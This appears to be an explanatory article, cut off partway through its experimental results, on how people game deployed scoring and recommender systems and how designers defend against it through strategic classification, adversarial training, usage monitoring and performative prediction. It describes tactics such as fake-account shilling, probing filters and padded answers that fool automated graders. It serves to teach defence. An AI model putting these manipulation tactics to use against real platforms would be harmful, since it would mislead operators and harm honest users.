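# Gaming and manipulation of deployed AI systems: training against known strategies and monitoring usage

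## What gaming a deployed AI system means

Gaming a deployed AI system means changing what the system observes to get a better outcome, without changing the quality its operator wants to measure. For example, one medical exam question describes a 26-year-old man with tingling fingers and toes, weakening legs and a recent respiratory infection, and asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome. A student who is unsure may list this alongside two or three other disorders that roughly fit. The exam's guidelines count such a list as wrong. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated grader marked 43.5% of simulated lists of this kind as right.

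The grader compares each new answer with a set of answers that people have already scored, finds the most similar one and copies its mark. A list of diagnoses that includes the correct one will often resemble the correct answers in that set, and the comparison does not detect that the student never chose a single diagnosis.

Other graders are harder to fool this way. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026), language models judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Vague responses that offered several candidate answers mostly scored lower than plain ones, though one small model was an exception. The attacks were simple, using the same prompt for every question and not adapting to the grader.

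Both graders are scoring systems, which are models that give a person, text or item a number or class that a decision depends on. A recommender system chooses or orders items for a user, usually by learning from many users' past behaviour. The person who games a recommender is often a seller or musician who wants an item shown to other people, rather than the user it serves. Gaming in this sense is something users and outside parties do. An AI model that exploits errors in its own training reward is a separate problem.

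### Gaming and improvement

Some people raise their score by becoming better at the thing the score measures. This is improvement, and they deserve the higher score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a student who can study the material, learn tricks specific to the test format, or cheat. All three raise the mark, which is all the teacher sees. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who counted seven kinds of test preparation, including working harder, coaching, and cheating, and thought that advocates of high-stakes tests wanted only three of them.

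*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses "gaming" only for actions that are neither dishonest nor forbidden. In its example, children from homes with many books have been found to do better at school. If a school based admissions on the number of books, parents could buy an attic full of unread ones. Common usage also includes fake accounts and paid reviews, which, like the unread books, change a score without changing the quality it is meant to measure.

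Whether the quality changes depends on cause and effect, which are not always obvious. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. They have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but they have gamed the screen if skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing. The applicants' behaviour and the data the company collected beforehand are the same in both cases.

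They turn this into a formula. Let Y be the true quality and f the decision rule. The improvement that f encourages is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where E is the average over the population. If I(f) is above zero the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Since this is an average, a rule can pass the test while some applicants game it. Nor does the rule have to rely on things that cause the quality. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but where studying is cheaper than cheating, grading by exam still makes people learn.

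Strategic classification is the theory of learning a decision rule when people can change their features at a cost after seeing the rule. It classically assumed that these changes don't affect the true label, which ruled out improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption, so its model allows both manipulation and improvement, and the line between them shifts with the rule in use. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) also models people who do some of both, with a classifier that sees only the features they report.

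The two words also imply a moral judgment. Miller and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" here usually mean good and bad for the operator. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule that governs them. An operator who measures the wrong thing will treat as gaming what an applicant considers self-defence.

### Why a good measure goes bad

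A measure can predict well for years and fail soon after decisions start to depend on it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

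Goodhart later helped work out the mechanism for machine learning. In Hennessy and Goodhart's *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), a statistician fits a linear model to past data that nobody has tampered with, then publishes it, so future applicants can see the weights. In the simplest version, an applicant can shift an input by an amount a at a cost of ca²/2, where c sets how hard tampering is. If the input has a positive weight β, the shift adds βa to the prediction, so the applicant's best choice is a = β/c. This raises the prediction by β²/c without changing the real outcome, so doubling the weight quadruples the error.

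In that version, tampering is equally hard for everyone, so every score rises by the same amount and the order of applicants stays the same. Rankings become less accurate when tampering is easier for some people than for others, or when only some of them know the rule.

Gaming is not the only way for a measure to decay. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

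- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors, so top scorers are on average worse than they look. No choice of measure avoids this unless it is exact.
- Extremal: very high scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked that the measure worked.
- Causal: the operator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a dense group of windmills changes the wind speeds that justified building them.
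- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, act on the measure.

Only the adversarial mechanism is gaming, so a drop in accuracy after deployment is weak evidence of gaming until someone has ruled out the other mechanisms.

Researchers disagree about how common gaming is. Operators often defend secrecy by saying that people would exploit a published rule. Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) reply that people can game a decision-making algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Whether they can depends on how loosely the measure tracks what the decision-maker cares about and how easily people can alter it. An applicant cannot change her age, for example. Hardt and colleagues are also sceptical of secrecy, but they consider gaming a serious threat and think people will learn the rule anyway. The two sides disagree partly because they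 have different systems in mind. Cofone and Strandburg write about decisions on people, who usually have one record each and few ways to change it, whereas someone who can open a hundred accounts has many more ways to game a system.

### What the user controls

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, and sort people's moves into avoidance, alteration and obfuscation. Sorting gaming by what the person controls is more useful to a defender, because that determines where traces will appear.

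Some people control the facts or behaviour that a system records about them. A borrower whose lender checks card balances on one day of the month can clear them the day before with a relative's money and return the money the day after. Such changes can hurt the person who makes them. Kleinberg and Raghavan recount Virginia Eubanks's worry that families will forgo food aid because a child-welfare risk score counts past use of public services.

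Others control the content they submit, such as an essay, a CV or a web page. A job applicant can paste phrases from the job advertisement into a CV, and a site owner can stuff a page with popular search terms. The exam student with a list of diagnoses is also in this group.

A person may also control some of the feedback a system learns from, such as ratings, clicks or plays. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews, or to check in at the door so that it looks busy.

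People can also game a system by using many accounts. A seller with two hundred accounts, for example, can rate a product two hundred times and shift its average rating. A fake profile is an account created to feed a recommender false ratings or clicks, and researchers call this attack shilling or profile injection. People who run many accounts tend to direct them at the same targets at about the same times, a pattern known as lockstep behaviour.

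Finally, a person can probe the system. A spammer, for example, sends slightly different versions of a message to his own inboxes and notes which ones arrive. Each attempt gains him little, but together the results reveal the filter's rule, which is why Hardt and colleagues expect outsiders to learn a secret classifier from its decisions. Probing is mostly preparation for one of the other kinds of gaming.

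### Training and monitoring as one cycle

An operator can respond by training the model on known tricks or by watching how people use it. In practice these form a single loop:

1. Collect the gaming strategies already known. A gaming strategy is a repeatable way of getting an undeserved outcome, such as listing several answers to one exam question.
2. Produce examples of each and give them their correct labels.
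3. Retrain the model on the honest and the manipulated examples together.
4. Deploy it.
5. Watch usage for patterns that honest people rarely produce.
6. Investigate what the monitoring flags.
7. Add any new strategy to the list, and start again.

Adversarial training covers the first three steps. The model learns from manipulated examples with correct labels and so stops rewarding the manipulation. The training depends most on the first step, because nobody can label examples of an unknown trick. To check how well the protection extends to new tricks, researchers keep one trick, called a held-out strategy, out of training and use it only in the test.

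Usage monitoring searches records of what accounts do, when and with whom. It can find tricks nobody has listed, provided they leave a trace in the records. It depends most on the sixth step, because a flag is only a suspicion until someone investigates it, and uninvestigated flags are not reliable data for the next round of training. The signals must also be hard to fake. *Deep Entity Classification*, a paper on detecting abusive accounts in social networks, lists features that resist manipulation as its first requirement, followed by enough correctly labelled accounts and the capacity to cover perhaps billions of accounts.

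Training against known strategies and monitoring usage suit different tricks. A student who submits a single list of diagnoses leaves almost nothing for monitoring to find, but the trick is visible in the text of the answer. When someone uses two hundred fake accounts, each rating looks ordinary on its own, and only the pattern across accounts is odd.

In *Facebook Immune System*, Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla gave an early description of such a loop. Their system checked for phishing, fraud and spam in real time, and they divided the contest with attackers into four phases. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* describes these phases: an attack first runs largely unhindered; the defenders notice it but have no coherent response; the defence makes it ineffective; and the attacker eventually notices and begins to change methods. The attacker holds the initiative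 in the first two phases and the defender in the last two, so the defender gains by noticing attacks quickly and by making each change of method slow and expensive for the attacker. Slides by Stein (2011) list spam reports, hidden posts and rejected friend requests among the defender's resources, so ordinary users do some of the detecting.

Security researchers have long complained that this loop leaves the defender a step behind. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a reactive arms race that never ends, and recommends that designers model the adversary and simulate attacks before deployment. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) claims only that simulating attacks in advance typically slows the race, because adversaries then need more time, skill and money to find a weakness. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review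 of research on attacks against machine learning, argues that reacting through timely detection and frequent retraining can sometimes work better than preparing only for attacks that may never come. The seven steps allow both approaches, because the list in step one can include tricks that designers imagined and tricks they detected.

### Two error measures and four kinds of evidence

A system's false positive rate is the share of cases without a property that it wrongly marks as having it. In grading, this is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right, so a high rate lets people who game the system get credit for wrong answers. In monitoring, it is the share of honest accounts that the detector flags, so a high rate leads to penalties for honest users.

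Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are manipulative. It can be poor even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are manipulative, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9,000 manipulative accounts and 9,900 honest ones. The false positive rate is 1%, but precision is about 48%, so an operator who banned every flagged account would ban more honest accounts than manipulative ones. Neither figure counts the manipulative accounts the detector missed, and on a live platform that number is usually unknown.

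Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions about costs and knowledge. An experiment can show that a trick or defence has a certain effect under the conditions the researchers set up. Measurement on a live platform can show how much detectable manipulation occurs there, and a case report can show that something happened at least once, and how.

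## Theory of users who respond to a scoring rule

Strategic classification models gaming as a two-move game, whose standard form comes from Hardt and colleagues. In their version, a designer called Jury publishes a rule, and then a person called Contestant responds to it.

Jury wants to know a true property h(x) of each person, such as whether a child will do well at school, where x stands for the person's features. The published rule f gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant knows f and can swap his features x for other features y at a cost c(x, y), which Jury also knows. He chooses the y with the highest value of

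f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance raises a person's payoff from −1 to +1, so they will give up as much as 2 units of payoff to get it. Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom f gives the same result on their new features as h gives on their original ones.

Jury must commit to a rule before Contestant moves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Jury chooses the rule that gives it the highest payoff once Contestant has made his best reply. Brückner and Scheffer used this order of moves in 2011, for linear rules and a cost that grows with the square of the distance moved. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) treated the contest as zero-sum, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. That assumption suits spam filtering but fits school admissions poorly, because a good school and a good student both gain when the school admits the student.

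How hard Jury's problem is depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues solve it for separable costs, where moving from x to y costs the price of y minus the price of x, or nothing if y is cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Since people can move for free between features with the same price, Jury can set a cut-off on price alone without losing accuracy. For each person in the training data, the algorithm works out the highest price they could reach by spending 2, and treats it as a possible cut-off. It then picks the cut-off that would make the fewest mistakes after everyone had moved. With enough data, this comes as close as Jury likes to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

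Another test of the method used review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and a cost function that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by altering a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was partly wrong.

### What a higher cut-off costs honest people

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people at 60 or above are qualified. Each added point takes effort worth a tenth of the benefit of passing, so nobody will add more than ten points.

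If the designer sets the cut-off at 60, everyone from 50 up will pass, including a tenth of the population who are not qualified. Moving the cut-off to 70 restores perfect accuracy, because reaching it is worthwhile only for people above 60. But the qualified people between 60 and 70, a quarter of all qualified people, must now raise their scores to pass, which they didn't have to do before. Someone at 69 gives up a tenth of the benefit of passing and someone at 60 gives up all of it, so the average loss in this group is half the benefit.

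People spend the same total on raising their scores under both cut-offs. The spenders are unqualified people who score between 50 and 60 when the cut-off is 60, and qualified people who score between 60 and 70 when it is 70.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to qualified people the social burden. They define it as the average, over everyone who is qualified, of the least a person would have to spend to pass. For the example it comes to this:

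| Cut-off | Unqualified people who pass (share of everyone) | Qualified people who fail (share of everyone) | Social burden (share of the benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 65 | 5% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 70 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 75 | 0% | 5% | 28.1% |

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever looking more qualified always takes more effort and looking less qualified takes none. Any rule that is more accurate than the one a designer would choose if nobody gamed also puts a higher burden on qualified people. The Stackelberg equilibrium, here the cut-off of 70, has the highest accuracy and the highest burden of any cut-off worth considering. A cut-off of 75 is less accurate and puts a higher burden on qualified people.

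They argue that designers should often choose an intermediate cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 65 removes half of the errors while imposing a quarter of the burden. They also describe an aid organisation that uses a model to decide who gets help after a disaster. The people who most need help may find it very hard to change their records, so a strict rule would be cruel, but a lax one would let others use up the aid.

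### People who cannot raise their scores

So far everyone has found it equally hard to raise their score. Suppose instead that a fifth of the people at every score cannot raise it at all, perhaps because they lack the money or don't know how. With a cut-off of 70, the only mistakes are people in this group who score between 60 and 70, who fail although they are qualified. They make up 2% of the population, or one in twenty qualified people. With a cut-off of 60 they would pass, but so would unqualified people who can raise their scores, who make up 8% of the population. A designer who counts both errors equally will therefore choose 70, and would do so until half of the people at every score were unable to raise it.

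*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) considers a designer who must apply the same rule to two groups, one of which faces a higher cost for any given change. Suppose that people with a true score of at least 60 are qualified, and that members of the first group will add up to ten points to their scores. Points cost the second group twice as much, so its members will add at most five. A cut-off of 70 would be perfect for the first group and 65 for the second. Anything in between admits some unqualified people from the first group and rejects some qualified people from the second. The paper proves more generally that the designer's mistakes always follow this pattern, even when she knows both groups' costs exactly.

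Hu and colleagues found that subsidising part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the disadvantaged group makes up 60% of the population. The designer then prefers a cut-off of 65, which misjudges 2% of people, to one of 70, which misjudges 3%. If the designer now pays half of the group's costs, everyone can afford ten points, and a cut-off of 70 makes no mistakes. But a qualified member of the subsidised group who scores 64 used to need one point, which cost her a fifth of the benefit. She now needs six points at a tenth each, or three fifths in total. Nobody in either group gains from the subsidy. The designer gains if the mistakes would have cost her more than the subsidy does.

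Milli and colleagues measure this kind of inequality by the "social gap", the difference between two groups' burdens. A gap can arise even when both groups face the same costs, if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. They looked for this in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cut-off widened the gap at every cost per point the researchers tried. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers assumed the costs, so the study shows the direction of the effect and provides little evidence about its size.

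### Training with a predicted response

A designer can find a rule like the cut-off of 70 by simulating people's reactions during training. Ordinary training chooses the rule that makes the fewest or smallest errors on past examples. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, change each example first, to what the person would submit under the rule in question. They call this strategic empirical risk minimisation. The designer chooses f to minimise

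Σ L(Δ_f(x_i), y_i, f) + λR(f),

where x_i and y_i are the features and true label of past person i, Δ_f(x_i) is that person's predicted reply to f, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. R is an optional extra penalty with weight λ. The rule f appears twice, because it determines both how people change their features and how the model then judges them. In the example, ordinary training on honest past scores would choose 60. Training with the predicted response would choose 70, because the simulation shows the 10% error before any real applicant has exploited it.

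Models learn by small adjustments, which is difficult when people's best responses change abruptly. Under a cut-off of 60, somebody at 51 moves to 60 and somebody at 49 stays put. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the sharp accept-or-reject step with a smooth curve. They then solve each person's choice as a series of easier optimisation problems, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in the rule would alter the response. The rule must be linear in the features people can change, but it can take any form in the others.

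This resembles adversarial training, except that the manipulated examples come from a model of costs instead of a list of known tricks, and are recalculated for every candidate rule. It can therefore cover changes nobody has seen yet, but if the costs are wrong, the examples will be too. Suppose the designer sets a cut-off of 70 and points turn out to cost half as much as she thought. People will then add up to twenty points, and everyone from 50 up passes again. If points cost twice as much as she thought, qualified people between 60 and 65 give up and fail.

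For this situation, Levanon and Rosenfeld propose choosing the rule with the best worst-case performance across a plausible range of costs. If people might raise their scores by anywhere from five to twenty points, that rule is a cut-off of 72.5, which misjudges at most 7.5% of people. A designer could narrow the range by estimating costs from real behaviour, as researchers have done in Kenya.

The extra penalty R can steer training towards rules that burden users less, for example by making it easier for a rejected applicant to reverse the decision. Levanon and Rosenfeld report that this can benefit users a lot for a small loss of accuracy. They also wrote that methods for strategic classification were not in widespread use in 2021, which they attributed to a literature that was mostly theoretical and relied on strong assumptions.

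### Repeated retraining

Many operators simply deploy a model, wait for new data and retrain. This needs no theory of how people respond, but it may not lead to the best rule.

In a version of the same example, scores are whole numbers and the designer eventually finds out who was qualified. She starts with a cut-off of 60. Everyone from 50 to 59 moves up to 60, so in the new data a score of 60 mostly belongs to unqualified people, while scores of 61 and above still belong to qualified ones. Retraining moves the cut-off to 61. The same thing happens there, and the cut-off climbs one point at a time until it reaches 65. Those at 65 are then the unqualified people who started between 55 and 59 and the qualified people who started between 60 and 65. The qualified group is larger, so raising the cut-off again would appear to increase the error. The designer stops with a 5% error, although a cut-off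 of 70 would have none.

The cut-off stops at 65 only with some learning methods. Nobody now shows a score between 55 and 64, so any cut-off in that gap fits the data equally well. A method that places the cut-off in the middle of the gap would return to about 60 and start the climb again.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of this process. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it was meant to predict. Gaming is one cause, but there are others. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes slow.

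Let D(θ) be the data that appear after the designer deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the current model's D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data that follow its own deployment. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the example, a cut-off of 70 is optimal, and 65 is stable if the designer keeps it when they see no reason in the data to move it.

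Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if people respond weakly enough. The condition uses three numbers:

- ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a high γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.

When any two models are each retrained on the data they produce, the distance between them becomes at most εβ/γ times what it was. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below one, and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. If the factor is a half, the distance to the stable model at least halves every round. Under a further condition on the loss, the stable model is also close to the optimal one when ε is small. The cut-off example meets none of the conditions on the loss, because a count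 of right and wrong answers changes in jumps. Its stable and optimal rules can therefore be far apart.

The condition on ε is tight, meaning that retraining can fail whenever it does not hold. In the simplest example, a designer predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

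They also simulated a lender, using records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could change three of ten features, including how many credit lines they had open. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when features were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy to change. Adjusting the model by one small step each round also settled in some runs, although every run violated the condition that guarantees it will. This method may therefore still work for a designer whose problem doesn't meet the condition. Because the applicants followed a formula, the simulation checks the mathematics but cannot show how real borrowers would behave.

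Retraining requires only fresh data with true labels, but the errors in every round affect real people. Training with a predicted response can target the optimal rule directly, but it requires a believable model of how people react. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a designer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, she would have to know what data every other model would have produced. If she can simulate people's reactions accurately, she can run all the rounds of retraining on a computer before deploying anything.

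### Secrecy

People cannot aim at a rule they do not know. In the cut-off example, if users knew nothing about the rule, the designer could set the cut-off at 60 and classify everyone correctly without qualified people having to raise their scores, which no published cut-off can achieve.

Even Hardt and colleagues allowed that secrecy might be necessary in some cases, but people are rarely completely ignorant of a secret rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. They ask what happens when a designer keeps a rule built to withstand gaming secret and people respond to their own estimates of it.

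They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the designer's rule and f̂ is people's estimate of it. The first term is the error rate when people respond to the estimate, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. A positive price means that the designer would have done better to publish.

A small error in people's estimate of the cut-off can cause a large error in the outcome. Suppose the secret cut-off is 70 and people believe it is 68. Only 2% of them have scores between the two. But everyone between 60 and 68 moves up to 68 and fails, and those between 68 and 70 stay where they are because they expect to pass, so they fail too. All of these people are qualified, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. Guessing too high does less harm. If people believe the cut-off is 72, those between 60 and 62, who are 2% of the population,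 give up and fail, and others waste money on points they don't need.

Secrecy can also reduce the designer's errors. If the designer uses a secret cut-off of 60 and people believe it is 58, unqualified people move to 58 and fail, and the designer makes no mistakes. Secrecy helps here because the designer built no allowance for gaming into the rule. A cut-off of 70 includes such an allowance, but it works only if qualified people know how much they have to raise their scores. Much of the dispute over secrecy therefore depends on whether the operator's rule includes an allowance for gaming.

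Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. The designer used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, and each simulated applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's applications and results. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points with small samples, and still about 4 when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than a real applicant would see. Among qualified applicants who would have passed if they had known the rule, roughly half failed when they had only a few examples.

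The researchers also let applicants learn about the rule from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but nearly all of her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and lost the loan. Applicants with few contacts were at a particular disadvantage.

No real applicants changed anything in this study, and the labels were Prosper's own risk scores, not repayment records. The results also assume a designer who wrongly believes that people know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that if she could predict people's estimates of the rule, she could account for them in training, and the usual guarantees would hold again. If she can't, keeping the rule secret leaves her unsure how applicants will respond, just as they are unsure of the rule.

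### When a rule can reward improvement

In all of these models, the people themselves stay the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan let people improve, and ask when a scoring rule can make improvement the better choice. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the designer sees only the features.

In the full version of their classroom example, the teacher sees a homework mark as well as a test mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose that an hour of study adds 3 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 5 to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 5 to the homework. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 5 points to the final grade and an hour of study adds 3. If both count equally, an hour of study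 still adds 3 points, but an hour of either shortcut adds only 2.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test's weight is between 40% and 60%.

Now suppose that each shortcut adds 7 points an hour. A student can earn the same points as an hour of study with about 26 minutes of cheating and 26 minutes of looking up answers, leaving 8 minutes to spare. No weighting can now make studying the better choice, because the shortcuts earn the same points in less time.

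Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general condition for when a scoring rule can produce the effort its designer wants. If people can get better features by shifting effort from the actions the designer wants to other actions, no rule that rewards higher features can prevent it. If they can't, a weighted sum of the features is enough to produce the desired effort. In the first case, adjusting the formula won't help, so the designer has to observe something new or make the shortcuts harder.

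*Strategic classification* in its original form also leaves out the possibility that gaming fails. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares manipulation, which takes less effort but may not work, with improvement, which takes more effort but is reliable. People close to the cut-off choose manipulation because they need only a little luck. People further away choose to improve if the effort is low enough, and nobody improves if it is very high. Moving the cut-off changes who does what, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort each action takes and how well it works. The paper suggests a parallel with reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grades, but this is weak evidence at best, since many other things could explain the correlation.

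### What the results assume

Most of these results require the designer to know how much it costs users to change their data. Perdomo and colleagues do not need a cost function, but they do need a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model, which is also hard to know in advance. Their theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the designer deploys it. That assumption fails if people get better at gaming with practice. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest that a designer who expects people to learn slowly could start with a lenient cut-off and raise it over time.

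The models also assume that people are rational, meaning that each person finds the best response to the scoring rule and makes exactly that change. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave behavioural biases to future work, and Milli and colleagues doubt that people play best responses. Experiments have since found that people fall short of this standard. The assumption matters most for qualified people. If half of those who score between 60 and 70 never realise that they need more points, a cut-off of 70 rejects them just as it would if they were unable to gain any.

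Finally, the model assumes that each person has one set of features and receives one decision. This is reasonable for a school or a bank that checks identities. Where accounts are easy to create, an applicant can probe for a secret cut-off under a series of new names and loses little if an account is closed. Recommender systems fit the model even less well. A seller with two hundred fake accounts wants nothing for the accounts themselves, and the cost of changing one person's features is almost no guide to what his scheme will cost him.

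## Experiments and surveys with real users

Designing a rule that anticipates gaming requires an estimate of how hard it is for people to change the behaviour the rule measures. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated this by paying smartphone owners in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. They then tested the resulting rule on people who could earn money by gaming it, which they believe was the first such field test.

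The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones, and by one 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money themselves, so they paid people if their phone use looked like that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

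The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and time spent in other apps. Each Wednesday the app offered them a challenge that ran until the following Tuesday, and the researchers sent any winnings by mobile money. Almost everything participants did to win more was gaming, because making extra calls for a week does not make a person richer or more intelligent.

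### What it costs to change a behaviour

In some weeks participants received a flat payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In others the app rewarded one behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers randomly varied which behaviour was rewarded and by how much, so the difference between weeks with and without a reward shows how much people will change a behaviour for a given amount.

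To turn these differences into costs, they assumed, as Hennessy and Goodhart did, that the cost of a change grows with its square, but they let people differ in skill. Let c be the cost of changing a behaviour and γ a person's skill at gaming, set at 1 for a typical person. If the app pays her β cents per action, her best number of extra actions is

a = γβ/c,

so the shift is proportional to the reward divided by the cost. The estimated cost was about 0.035 for a text sent and 0.48 for a call made. A reward of one cent per action should therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The raw data show about 25 extra texts for each cent, with a wide margin of error.

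The number of incoming calls was more than twice as hard to change as the number of outgoing calls, since somebody else has to make them. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier than others did. Unexplained differences between people were much larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill at gaming found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

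The responses supported the assumption about costs reasonably well. People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the reward, although they reacted less to penalties than to payments.

### Putting the costs into the rule

Suppose the designer wants to pay each person an amount y that depends on a fixed trait, such as income. The rule pays α plus β_k for each action of type k. A standard method chooses the weights that fit people's unpaid behaviour x_k. The manipulation-aware method, which the researchers call strategy-robust, instead minimises the average of

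[y − α − Σ β_k(x_k + γβ_k/c_k)]²,

where the sum runs over the behaviours in the rule. The term in round brackets is what the person will do once the rule is in force.

Gaming raises a person's payout by γΣβ_k²/c_k, where γ is their skill at gaming, β_k is the weight on behaviour k, and c_k is how hard that behaviour is to change. If everyone had the same γ, lowering the constant term α would cancel this, but skill varies and the designer doesn't know who has more of it. The method therefore tends to shrink the weights on behaviours that are easy to change, because differences in skill distort payouts most there. When the researchers left these hidden differences out of their model, it predicted the performance of disclosed rules about as poorly as a model with no gaming.

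For the challenge that rewarded people for looking like high earners, the two methods produced these rules:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Standard rule (cents per action) | Manipulation-aware rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | not used |
| Evening text, sent or received | 0.057 | not used | −0.121 |

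Calls were costly to change and kept most of their weight, while texts sent lost almost three quarters of theirs.

Dropping every feature that people can easily change is a simpler defence, but it can discard useful information. Average battery level was among the best predictors in the data, and anyone can keep a phone charged. In the researchers' simulations, the manipulation-aware rule did better than a rule that left out the features that were easiest to change.

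They also simulated repeated retraining, using the costs they had measured. The retrained standard rule performed nearly as well as the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The retrained rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained.

### Secret and disclosed rules

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people it classified as having a certain trait. The traits included high income, intelligence, advanced technical skills and being married. Participants were randomly assigned the standard or the manipulation-aware rule, and the rule was randomly kept secret or disclosed. All participants learned the trait and the maximum reward, but only those with a disclosed rule saw the formula and could use a calculator with sliders to see what different behaviour would earn.

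People were bad at guessing secret rules. Across the challenges, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the secret rule rewarded. Disclosing the rules raised this to 75.4%. Most of the individual changes were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the pattern across challenges is better evidence than any single estimate.

The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them given their real traits. (It is a root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight.) Averaged over all the traits, the errors were:

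| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

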